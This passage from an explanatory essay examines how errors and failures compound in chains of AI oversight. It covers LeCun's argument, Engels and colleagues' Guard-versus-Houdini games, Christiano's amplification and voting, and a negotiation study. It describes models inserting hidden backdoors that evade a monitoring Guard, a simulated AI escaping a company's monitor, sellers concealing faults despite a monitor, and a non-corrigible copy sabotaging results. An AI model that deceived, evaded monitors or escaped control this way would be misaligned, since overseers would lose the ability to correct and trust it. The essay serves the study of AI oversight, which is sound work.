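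*q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1)

With a clean rate of 1% and *c* = 0.2, the tenth step fails about 5.2% of the time. The factor 1 + *c* has the same role as *r* = 1.2. The paper offers the rule as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The rule no longer holds once the predicted probabilities approach 1.

In a chain of AIs, *r* probably depends on whether messages are passing to more capable AIs or to less capable ones. A more capable receiver may notice that a request is garbled, but a less capable one has little chance of correcting a faulty forecast.

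Designers can limit errors without making every link damp them. If *r* is 1.2 at every link but someone restores the message to exactly what the sender meant after the fifth, the error after ten links is about 7.4 instead of 26. Finding someone who knows what the sender meant is difficult, and often requires going back to the sender.

### Information that later links cannot recover

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits how much a chain can repair. Suppose that *X* is the original message, *Y* is the version that one agent receives, and *Z* is whatever it makes of *Y* without any other source of information about *X*. Then

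*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. However capable the agent is, its version cannot contain more information about the original than the version it received. If an agent would turn both "without penalty" and "for a modest fee" into "on customary terms", nobody later in the chain can tell from those words which the client said.

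*Information Theory of Molecular Communication* explains a stronger result for most noisy links. Each link preserves at most a fixed fraction *η* < 1 of the information that reaches it (a different *η* from the tolerance above), so the information falls exponentially with the number of links. For a yes/no link with error rate *e* = 5%, the fraction is (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.81. A verdict equally likely to be yes or no starts with one bit of information, of which about 0.71 bits remain after one link and 0.09 after ten.

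This loss supports the objection to chained oversight that intermediaries lose information each time they simplify a question for humans. Suppose the top AI's question is whether "without penalty" also rules out forfeiting a deposit if the client leaves during a dispute. Each AI below simplifies the question a little more, until the client hears "Would you mind losing some money?" The AIs then pass her answer back up the chain as if she had answered the original question.

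The intermediaries may not be able to answer for the client, either. If the top AI cannot infer her preference from everything she has written, less capable AIs with the same material are unlikely to do better, and if it can, it doesn't need to ask them. Even the client may not know what she wants until somebody explains the choice. The intermediaries are most useful if they know something the top AI does not, perhaps from long conversations with her, or if they can divide a hard question into several that she can answer.

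Dividing questions works well if the links are reliable. Twenty yes/no answers that arrive intact can distinguish about a million possibilities. If each answer has to cross ten links, each with a 5% error rate, and the agents only relay what they hear, the twenty answers together carry at most 1.8 bits, which is less than the two bits needed to choose reliably among four equally likely possibilities.

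Agents can preserve much more of a message if they do more than relay it. Engineers faced this problem with long telephone lines, where repeaters pass a signal from one stretch to the next. If each station can decode the whole message and encode it afresh, the line can carry as much as its weakest stretch, but this requires long blocks of text. If the stations can handle only blocks of a fixed size, the line's capacity falls exponentially as links are added, towards what it could carry with no errors, which for many noisy channels is nothing. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (2021) studies how long a row of relays needs to deliver a single bit when each can send it repeatedly. If every relay sends a yes/no verdict three times and the next takes the majority, the error rate per link falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of a wrong verdict after ten links falls from 32.6% to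 6.8%.

Repeating a request helps less when an AI misunderstands it, since the AI will probably misunderstand it the same way each time. Adding the client's reason, for example that she may have to sell the business, might be a better form of redundancy. An agent that receives this reason along with "on customary terms" has grounds to suspect an error.

The data processing inequality limits how much a version can reveal about the original, but an agent can still use general knowledge to make corrections that improve its guess, as the clerk did. If the agent also has independent information about this particular client, such as her letters, the inequality no longer applies in its simple form, because the message is not the agent's only source.

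Correcting messages from general knowledge can erase unusual requests, though. Suppose that 90% of clients want to be able to leave a contract early, and that a yes/no message about this crosses ten links, each with a 5% error rate. An agent that receives "no" should still think "yes" more likely, because only about 19% of the messages that arrive as "no" started as "no". If the agent always answers "yes" instead of repeating what it received, its error rate falls from 32.6% to 10%. But its answer no longer depends on what the client said, and it is wrong for every client who said "no". Someone who measured only average accuracy would think the chain had improved.

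### False alarms

Under Armstrong's restart rule, false alarms also compound. If each of *n* links raises a false alarm with probability *f*, independently of the others, a sound chain passes without one with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. With ten links and *f* = 5%, a false alarm stops a sound chain 40.1% of the time, the same as for missed faults at that rate. With 50 links, this happens 92% of the time, and people would need about 13 attempts on average to get a sound chain through.

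Stricter agents miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms. Suppose lenient agents each let a fault through 1% of the time and raise false alarms 5% of the time, while strict ones have rates of 0.2% and 15%. Over ten links, strictness lowers the chance of an undetected fault from 9.6% to 2.0% but raises the chance of a needless restart from 40% to 80%. A sound chain would then need about five attempts on average to finish. This may be worthwhile if each restart takes days, but not if it takes years of development.

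The harm a false alarm does also depends on what the alarm triggers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag suspicious steps in its answers to school maths problems. The model was then asked to recompute only those steps. It left almost all the correct steps unchanged, so false alarms did little harm, but it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors. In a ten-link chain where each link fails 5% of the time, removing 11.8% of each link's failures would lower the chain's failure rate only from 40.1% to about 36%.

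### LeCun's argument about long outputs

In slides for a Harvard talk, Yann LeCun (2024), formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the formula for independent failures to a different kind of chain. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. LeCun let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and halving *e* only doubles how long an answer can be for the same chance of being correct.

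LeCun repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors" and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that he had already conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption.

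Some of LeCun's more recent criticism of language models is based on other arguments. In April 2026 he argued that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He lists three limitations in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), and compounding errors are not among them. He also accepts in that work that some systems search for an answer by generating many candidates and selecting the best, though he no longer counts these as pure language models.

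Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. He proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of returning to the right track at each step. If a step goes wrong with probability *e* and a wrong answer recovers with probability *c*, the chance of being off track after *n* steps is

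*q*ₙ = [*e* / (*e* + *c*)] × [1 − (1 − *e* − *c*)^*n*]

With no recovery, this reduces to LeCun's formula, and with *c* = *e* it becomes the formula for a yes/no message. If *e* is 5% and *c* is 20%, the chance of being off track is 18.9% after ten steps and never exceeds 20%, however long the answer. Miranda suggests that recovery might come from a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and makes the model try again if a step fails. He describes how to test whether recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but does not report results.

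Other critics dispute the assumption that every token matters equally. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, from the many that grammar and context largely determine. If an answer has *k* key tokens and errors in the others are negligible, the chance that it is correct is about (1 − *e*)^*k*, where *e* is now the error rate for key tokens. They cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

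That share alone does not refute LeCun's argument. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, accuracy still falls exponentially, though more slowly. With a 1% error rate on each key token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 40% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, but they acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data. Their argument is also less reassuring for a chain of AIs, because almost every link passes on a judgement that later links rely on, so most links resemble key tokens.

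An older reply, from the discussion of *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, is that a model that reasons aloud can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant answered that a model trained only to imitate correct work may not know how to recover from a mistake no expert would make. When he had GPT-4 play chess against the program Stockfish, GPT-4 played well for a while, then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal. Training on examples of mistakes and their corrections would help, but there are far more ways to go wrong than any set of examples can cover.

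Later experiments support the view that models can sometimes recover from errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' solutions to maths problems. Every model tested corrected some of them within the same answer, including models whose developers had not advertised self-correction training. But inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), Petrova and Vejsiu describe earlier findings that models reliably fix errors attributed to someone else but miss the same errors in their own output. They offer a mathematical explanation, which still needs independent confirmation.

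If models do miss errors in their own output that they would catch in someone else's, a chain of separate agents has an advantage over one model checking its own work, because each agent receives its neighbour's output as someone else's. This does not help, though, if both agents would have made the same mistake for the same reason.

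## When a chain beats direct oversight

Dividing a capability gap among several links is safer than direct oversight only if each link's failure rate shrinks faster than the gap it crosses.

### How steeply risk has to rise

Suppose a single scale measures capability, and a link across a gap of *d* units fails at rate *c* × *d*^*k*. The constant *c* sets the general level of risk, and the exponent *k* determines how steeply risk rises with the gap. If *n* equal links cover a total gap *D*, each crosses *D*/*n* units. While the rates are small, their sum is close to the failure rate of the whole chain:

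*P* ≈ *n* × *c*(*D*/*n*)^*k* = *c* *D*^*k* × *n*^(1 − *k*)

Direct oversight is the case *n* = 1, so a chain of *n* links multiplies the direct failure rate by *n*^(1 − *k*), and splitting the gap helps only if *k* is greater than 1. Ten links cut the failure rate to a tenth if *k* = 2 and to a hundredth if *k* = 3. If *k* = 1, the number of links makes no difference. If *k* = 0.5, a ten-link chain fails about 3.2 times as often as direct oversight.

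Either case is plausible. A client who reads her contract carefully might catch nearly all the tricks of a slightly cleverer drafter but miss most of the tricks of a much cleverer one. Risk is then low across small gaps and climbs quickly as they widen, so *k* is above 1. A client who can't read the language of the contract is almost as helpless against a mediocre drafter as against a brilliant one. Even a small gap then carries most of the risk, so *k* is close to zero and every intermediary adds nearly as much risk as direct oversight would carry.

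### The cost of an extra link

If *k* is above 1, the formula recommends an endless number of links, each crossing almost no gap. But some risks do not shrink with the gap. Two copies of the same model can still misread an ambiguous sentence, and a developer can still hand over the wrong file. Let *f* be the part of a link's failure rate that stays the same however close the neighbours are. Then

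*P* ≈ *c* *D*^*k* × *n*^(1 − *k*) + *f* *n*

Another link lowers the first term and adds *f* to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives the number of links at which the two effects balance:

*n*\* = *D* × ((*k* − 1)*c* / *f*)^(1/*k*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *k* = 2, *D* = 10 and *c* = 0.005. Direct oversight then fails about 50% of the time. If *f* is 0.1%, the best chain has about 22 links and fails about 4.5% of the time. If *f* is 2%, the best chain has five links and fails about 20% of the time. Cleaner handovers therefore make each link safer and let the chain take smaller steps.

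The best step size, *D*/*n*\*, does not depend on *D*. In the example with *f* = 2%, it is two units whether the gap is ten units or twenty, so doubling the gap doubles the number of links and roughly doubles the failure rate. The failure rate of direct oversight would quadruple, unless it reached 100% first. A chain therefore compares better with direct oversight as the gap grows, even though the chain itself becomes less reliable. Over short gaps, direct oversight is better. In the same example, two links do better than one only if the gap is wider than about 2.8 units.

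The same reasoning applies to failure rates that do not follow a power of *d*. A designer should keep splitting links as long as widening a link's gap by 1% would raise its failure rate by more than 1%, and stop when the two percentages are equal. If the gaps shrink further, the failure rate falls more slowly than the gap does, and merging two links would make the chain safer.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

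Applying any of this requires measuring how the failure rate changes with the capability gap. Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in April 2025 by having language models play games against each other. They call the overseer the Guard and the opponent that tries to evade oversight the Houdini.

They rate both players with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *E*\_G and the Houdini's is *E*\_H, the Guard wins with probability

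*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*\_H − *E*\_G)/400))

Each model gets two ratings for every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model that is good at hiding something may be bad at finding it. The researchers fitted these ratings to the results of matches between all pairs of models. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points above its opponent wins 10 out of 11 matches, and one rated 400 points below wins 1 out of 11.

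Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since a model can win votes with a pleasing style. But it let them examine how much skill at a particular game a model gains from each extra point of general ability.

They expect the answer to change as models improve. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game, so small improvements make no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every chess game. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability. Eventually it levels off because nobody can play the game any better. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

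The team tested this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game for them. Weak models did badly, stronger ones did steadily better, and the best ones found the winning strategy, after which more general ability brought no improvement. Some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern, perhaps because of faults in the Chatbot Arena ratings.

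### From one game to a chain

In nested scalable oversight, a Guard that wins its game gives way to the model it has just overseen, which becomes the Guard in a game against a stronger Houdini. Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability into *n* equal steps and require the Guard to win every time. If the Guard wins step *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, the chain succeeds with probability

*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

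The simplest case is one in which every extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let *D* be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let *A* be the Guard's advantage, in rating points, over a Houdini of equal general ability. At each step the Houdini gains *D*/*n* points from being more capable, and the Guard keeps its *A* points. The difference between their ratings is therefore *D*/*n* − *A* at every step, and all the factors in the product are the same:

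*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

For a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, the formula gives these results.

| Number of links | Gap at each link | Chance of winning one link | Chance of winning all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Four links work best here. A four-link chain succeeds more than three times as often as direct oversight, but it still fails two times in three. With twenty links, the Guard faces an opponent barely more capable than itself in each game, but it has to win all twenty, so the chain is no better than direct oversight. This Guard loses one game in 11 even against an exact equal, so its loss rate per game can't fall below about 9% however many links are added. That 9% has the same role as *f* in the earlier formula.

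A Guard with no advantage (*A* = 0) does better with direct oversight than with any chain. Against a stronger Houdini, its chance of winning each step is below 50%, and every added step multiplies the total by another such chance. Over a gap of 800 points, direct oversight succeeds 0.99% of the time, two links 0.83% and four links 0.33%. Engels and colleagues prove with calculus that one step is best, but the result also follows from algebra. If *q* = 10^(*D*/(400*n*)), a chain succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *q*)^*n* and direct oversight with probability 1/(1 + *q*^*n*). Expanding (1 + *q*)^*n* gives 1 + *q*^*n* plus other positive terms, so the chain is always less likely to succeed. The same argument covers games that favour the Houdini when both players are equally capable, where the researchers had found this pattern numerically.

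Chains can do very well when the Guard's advantage is large. With an advantage of 955 points, the Guard loses about one game in 245 to an equally capable opponent. Over a capability gap of 800 points, direct oversight then succeeds 71% of the time, and a chain of five links succeeds 95% of the time. In some cases that Engels and colleagues computed, the best chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

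The best number of links has no exact formula, but it approaches *D* × ln(10)/400 as the Guard's advantage grows. Each link then crosses about 174 points. This is the same stopping rule as in the previous part. When failures are rare, the failure rate grows exponentially with the gap, and at 174 points a 1% wider gap means a 1% higher failure rate. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6, and the best whole number is nine.

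In one seemingly paradoxical numerical result, a larger gap in general ability makes the chain more likely to succeed if the ratings of the first Guard and the final Houdini in the game stay fixed. This happens because a Houdini that needs much more general ability to reach the same rating must be poor at the game for its level. Guards of the same general ability have a large advantage over it, which makes each link easier.

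### When the two sides improve at different speeds

The Guard's advantage can change along the chain. Engels and colleagues give an example with a gap of 2,000 points in which each point of general ability adds one point to a Guard's rating but two to a Houdini's. The first Guard has a 2,000-point advantage over a Houdini of its own ability, but this advantage falls to zero by the top of the chain. Direct oversight would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. The best chain has 11 links and, by their formula, succeeds about 8% of the time. Nearly all the failures occur near the top, where the Guard has a 50% chance of winning the tenth game and a 26% chance of winning the eleventh. The Guard is almost certain to win each of the first five games, so a developer who tested only the lower half of the chain would see almost no failures.

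All these chains use equal steps. When both sides improve at the same speed, equal steps work best, because widening one step lowers the chain's success rate more than narrowing another by the same amount raises it. When the speeds differ, unequal steps may do better, so the calculated success rates are lower bounds on what a well-designed chain of this kind could achieve.

Direct oversight is best where the skill curves are flat. If Guards have already reached the limit of their skill, promoting a more capable model to Guard brings no benefit. If the final Houdini is still too weak to play the game properly, an intermediate one would be no easier to beat.

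### The four games

Engels and colleagues then fitted their curves to results from four games meant to resemble real oversight. They used 14 models from several developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and various sizes of Llama, and ran most of the matches between February and April 2025.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) play against one Mafia member (the Houdini), whose identity they do not know. Every night the Mafia member eliminates a villager. Every day the surviving players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins if only one villager is left.

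In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, one of which is correct. The Guard reads the transcript and wins if it chooses the correct answer.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output for one input the Houdini chose, and does not make the Guard suspicious. The Guard sees the program without its comments and assesses it five times, and the majority verdict counts.

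In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. In each of five simulated months, each sends a list of five actions to a third model, the narrator, which determines what happens and, at the end, whether the AI has escaped. The team ran 50 games for each pair of models.

For each game, the researchers fitted lines showing how the two ratings change as general ability rises. They used these lines to calculate how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

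| Game | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, and faster than the Houdini's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | almost flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | almost flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | almost flat | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive given that a single judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. In the other three games, the Houdini would get past the best chain in at least 86% of attempts. Direct oversight would do no better, because the researchers chose the best number of links for each game and one link was among the options. Success falls further as the gap widens and is close to zero beyond about 1,000 points, according to Engels and colleagues' summary for a general audience.

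In Wargames, more capable Guards do better while more capable Houdinis hardly improve, as a designer of chains would want, yet the estimate is the lowest of the four. This suggests that the first Guard is already well behind Houdinis of its own ability. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favour the Guard at the outset, and that general ability should help the Guard much more than the Houdini.

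Overseers can get such a head start from better information. The Guard in Backdoor Code sees only the finished program. A developer could also give it the Houdini's written reasoning, several attempts at the same task, or a record of the model's internal activity. Each of these would raise *A* in the formula without making the Guard more intelligent.

### How far the estimates stretch the data

The 14 models have Chatbot Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the widest gap in any match was 274 points. The estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines continue in the same direction beyond the models tested. The Backdoor Code estimate of 10.0% depends heavily on this assumption. Within the tested range, the game favoured the Guards, and even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate comes from a steep Houdini line that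 overtakes an almost flat Guard line at higher ratings.

The line may not stay steep. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing hidden faults that worked, meaning that the program passed its tests and then failed on the chosen input. But once a fault worked, the Guard was no more likely to miss it if a strong model had written it than if a weak one had. The Houdinis' ratings rose because they got better at programming, rather than at hiding faults. Once nearly all their faults work, better programming will no longer raise their ratings much. More recent models may have learned to hide faults better, which these games could not show.

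The other games also have limitations. The team tried only one version of Mafia, with five villagers and one opponent. In Wargames, a model that writes a good escape plan might be unable to carry it out, and the narrator's opinion decides whether the plan works. In Debate, two real debaters might collude against the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. The Debate result also depends on the questions. The main experiment used questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and two other sets, on long reading passages and on logic, gave similar results. But on a set of simple yes/no questions, the judge's skill hardly rose with general ability, so a chain of such judges would gain little from promoting the more capable ones.

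### What winning a game does not settle

No model that lost as a Houdini then served as the Guard in another game, so the success rates for chains were calculated from single games rather than observed.

The calculation assumes that a beaten Houdini can serve as a trustworthy Guard. But the Houdini in the experiments was instructed to deceive, and finding the fault in its program doesn't make it fit to oversee the next model. Before the chain can continue, developers have to make the Houdini trustworthy or replace it, then confirm that they have succeeded. The formula doesn't account for how often this process fails. If it failed 10% of the time at each handover, independently of everything else, the best chain in the 800-point example would succeed about 24% of the time instead of 33%, because it has three handovers between its four links.

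Even a correct warning can be useless to an agent too weak to act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models negotiating over a used car. The seller had instructions not to reveal that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. The buyer's only information was the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and a published valuation of between $10,990 and $12,540. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and its messages, and alerted the buyer whenever the seller was concealing something. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of models.

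With the monitor's help, buyers walked away more often. But the less capable buyers often failed to turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and accepted exploitative deals after the monitor had told them about the deception. Sellers who knew about the monitor changed their behaviour but didn't give up concealment altogether. The experiment shows that detecting a problem and responding to it are separate skills, though it didn't test a chain and its sellers deceived buyers because they were instructed to. Nor did it repeat the games devised by Engels and colleagues, which Coffey and colleagues cite. A Guard in those games wins by noticing a hidden fault, but in a real chain it would also have to respond sensibly. If each of the four Guards in the 800-point example managed this 80% of the time, the chain's chance of success would fall from 33% to about 14%.

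A further objection is that later overseers in a chain may know less than earlier ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when one judge reads a model's answer and each later judge reads only the previous judge's verdict, later judges never have finer information than earlier ones, much as the data processing inequality predicts. In a chain of AIs, this applies to the reports that pass down to the human, who is in the position of the last judge. It does not apply to a Guard that examines a stronger model with its own questions and tests. This is a reason to let every agent see the original evidence as well as its neighbour's verdict, although a weak agent may not understand much of that evidence.

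### Links that fail together, and chains that run again

Multiplying the chances of success also assumes that the links are independent. Without that assumption, the four-link chain in the 800-point example could succeed anywhere from 4% to 76% of the time, and we can't tell from single games where in that range a real chain would fall.

Failures can also trigger one another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a study of when people should hand a project to an AI controller and when they should take it back, models incidents as self-exciting, meaning that each one temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. Such triggering would increase the harm that follows a failure, but it wouldn't change the chance that a chain finishes without one, because it starts only after the first failure. If each incident triggered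 0.5 more on average, each original failure would lead to an average of two incidents, including itself. If each triggered 0.9 more, the average would be ten.

Developers would also have to repeat the procedure, since they keep building more capable systems. Engels and colleagues suppose that each chain fails with probability *p*, that developers run one at regular intervals of length *τ*, and that any failure means a permanent loss of control. The probability of still being in control after time *t* is then (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). If developers ran one chain a year and each had a 1% chance of failure, this probability would fall to one half after 69 years. At 10%, it would take 6.6 years, and at the 48.3% that Engels and colleagues estimate for Debate, about one year.

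For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American target for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. For a chain of five links to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each link could fail only about once in 50,000. The team played 50 games per pair in Wargames, which is too few to confirm such a rate. Even 50 wins would show, with 95% confidence, only that the Guard loses less than about 6% of the time.

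## Amplification and the repair of errors by redundancy

Engineers often achieve failure rates as low as one in 50,000 with much less reliable parts by using several parts for the same job and comparing their outputs. Paul Christiano proposed doing the same with AI agents, because iterated amplification multiplies their failures along with their ability.

### A team that trains its successor

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a loop. A person receives a question that is too hard for her, such as whether a contract of several thousand pages is safe to sign. She divides it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of the current agent, A[*n*], and works out an answer from the replies. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together are more capable than one copy, though slower.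 Developers then train a new agent, A[*n*+1], to predict the team's answers directly, a step called distillation. In the next round, the person works with copies of A[*n*+1].

The first agent answers at random, so the person does all the work herself. The agent learns to copy her simplest answers. She can then combine those into slightly better answers, which the agent also learns. If she calls ten copies of the agent in each round and distillation loses nothing, the agent after six rounds does the work of about a million people.

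In amplification, unlike in nested oversight, the overseer at each link is stronger than the agent, because the team knows more than the agent it trains. The person expresses her standard for a good answer in how she divides the question and weighs the replies, so nobody has to supply a separate measure. This makes the method attractive for questions no human can grade, but it also means there is no outside score for detecting when a team has begun to fail.

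### Ten calls, ten chances to fail

If each copy of A[*n*] independently gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and one bad answer spoils the result, a team of ten copies fails 9.6% of the time, as does a ten-link chain. If A[*n*+1] imitates the team perfectly, it fails equally often, and a team of ten copies of A[*n*+1] fails 63% of the time. A third round brings the failure rate to almost 100%.

Many mistakes do not ruin the result. A wrong date in one reply, for example, may not affect the verdict on the contract. Christiano was more concerned about a copy that stops being corrigible and starts to work against the person. Such a copy can shape its reply to do as much damage as possible, so it is more reasonable to assume that one bad reply from it ruins the result.

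### Three copies and a vote

In October 2016 Christiano proposed to follow each increase in capability with a step that restores reliability, which he called reliability amplification. In place of one copy, the person consults three. They discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. If two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two of the three are bad. With a failure rate of *e* for each copy, the probability of this is

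3*e*² − 2*e*³ ≈ 3*e*²

A failure rate of 1% thus becomes about 0.03%. If the team then makes ten calls, each to a group of three, its failure rate is about 0.3%, which is still lower than the 1% of each original copy. A second round reduces it to about 0.03%. But voting does not bring the failure rate down if the agent starts out too unreliable, as these figures for ten calls per round show.

| Starting rate | Voting | After one round | After two | After three |
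|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | yes | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 3% | yes | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | yes | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

Each round makes the agent more reliable, slowly at first and then very fast, if its starting failure rate is below about 3.5%, and less reliable if the rate is above that. For a team that makes *N* calls, the threshold is roughly 1/(3*N*), so a person who divided her question a hundred ways would need copies that fail less than about 0.3% of the time. Voting also triples the number of calls.

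John von Neumann had found a similar threshold in 1956, when he studied how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. In one of his designs, every signal travels along several lines and components that take a majority of three inputs keep correcting it. These components fail too, with probability *ε*. If a signal arrives wrong with probability *η*, it leaves wrong with probability

*η*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

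The machine can never be more reliable than its last component, but if *ε* is below one sixth, the error can settle at a low level, close to *ε* when *ε* is small, however long the computation runs. Above one sixth, the error drifts towards one half, where the signal carries no information.

Amplification has the same kind of floor, because the person who combines the replies makes mistakes and the training that distils the team introduces errors. If these add failures at a rate *δ* in every round, each round changes the failure rate from *e* to about 30*e*² + *δ*. With *δ* = 0.1%, a failure rate that starts below about 3.2% settles just above 0.1%. With *δ* above about 0.8%, the failure rate keeps growing from any starting point.

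### What a vote costs in capability

Time that the copies spend on criticising each other's proposals is time they cannot spend on the question. Christiano therefore expects a vote to make the agent somewhat less capable. Let each combination of copies raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by *R*′, and let each vote lower capability by Δ and divide the failure rate by *R*. His condition for net progress is

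Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

Successive votes multiply their effects, so it takes log *R*′ / log *R* votes to undo the failures added by one combination. Suppose a combination adds five units of capability and multiplies failures by ten, while a vote removes two units and divides failures by four. Three combinations multiply failures by 1,000, and five votes divide them by 1,024. The agent gains 15 units and loses ten, so it ends up more capable and slightly more reliable. If a vote only halves failures, the repair takes ten votes and removes 20 units, leaving the agent less capable than when it started.

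If voting turns *e* into 3*e*², the condition is easy to meet once the agent is reliable enough, because *R* grows as *e* shrinks. Even if each vote removed as much capability as two combinations add, developers could still gain capability by running three combinations per vote. The failure rate would grow about 1,000-fold between votes, but it would still fall overall from any start below about 0.03%. Christiano did not count on this best case, and he called the general condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

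### Early trials

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop without voting on five small puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find where an item ends up after 32 applications, the team asks where it is after 16, then asks where the item found there ends up after 16 more. The agent learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a similar model trained directly on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

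Errors built up slightly. In the puzzle with the repeated rule, the team at each depth was slightly less accurate than the agent one level down, because the team needed several correct replies at once. The agent was in turn slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. Several features of the experiment kept these losses small. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and divided every question correctly. The most basic questions, such as where the rule sends one item, received the right answer automatically, so no error could start there. In a puzzle about finding routes, the algorithm also asked for two candidates, tested both and kept the better one. The experiment shows that the loop can be stable when the most basic answers are correct, but not that a person could divide real questions this well.

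In 2021, OpenAI used the same idea of dividing a task to have versions of GPT-3 summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step without reading the whole text. The results matched human-written summaries in quality for only about one book in twenty. If the model leaves an event out of a passage summary, the higher-level summaries cannot recover it, which makes this a harder test than puzzles whose basic facts the team can look up at any time.

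Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, wanted to measure how the overseer's failures affect the amplification loop and whether amplification needs a separate voting step. He planned to add deliberate overseer failures to the code from the 2018 experiments, first with training by imitation and then with training by reward. In his first trials, with a tiny model and easy tasks, the agent became more reliable than the team that trained it. That is plausible for random failures, since a model that sees many examples can learn the rule behind most of them without learning the mistakes that follow no rule.

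Möhn thought these trials yielded few insights, and mistakes in the set-up made some of his other results useless. Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. In March 2020 Möhn announced in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he was giving up the field, and he left the study unfinished.

Christiano expected training by reward to repair some errors without a vote, so it merited a separate test. Suppose the overseer grades each action between 0 and 1 and gives a random grade 1% of the time. A disastrous action that should get 0 then gets at most 0.01 on average, so the agent still has a strong incentive to avoid it. But an agent that could predict the overseer's errors could still exploit them.

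### Recognising a good answer

The figure of 3*e*² assumes that two sound copies always recognise each other's answers as good. Redundant computers can do this by comparing outputs, because all sound computers produce the same output. But three sound copies of an agent might draft three different, acceptable exit clauses for the client. Christiano therefore has each copy approve any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

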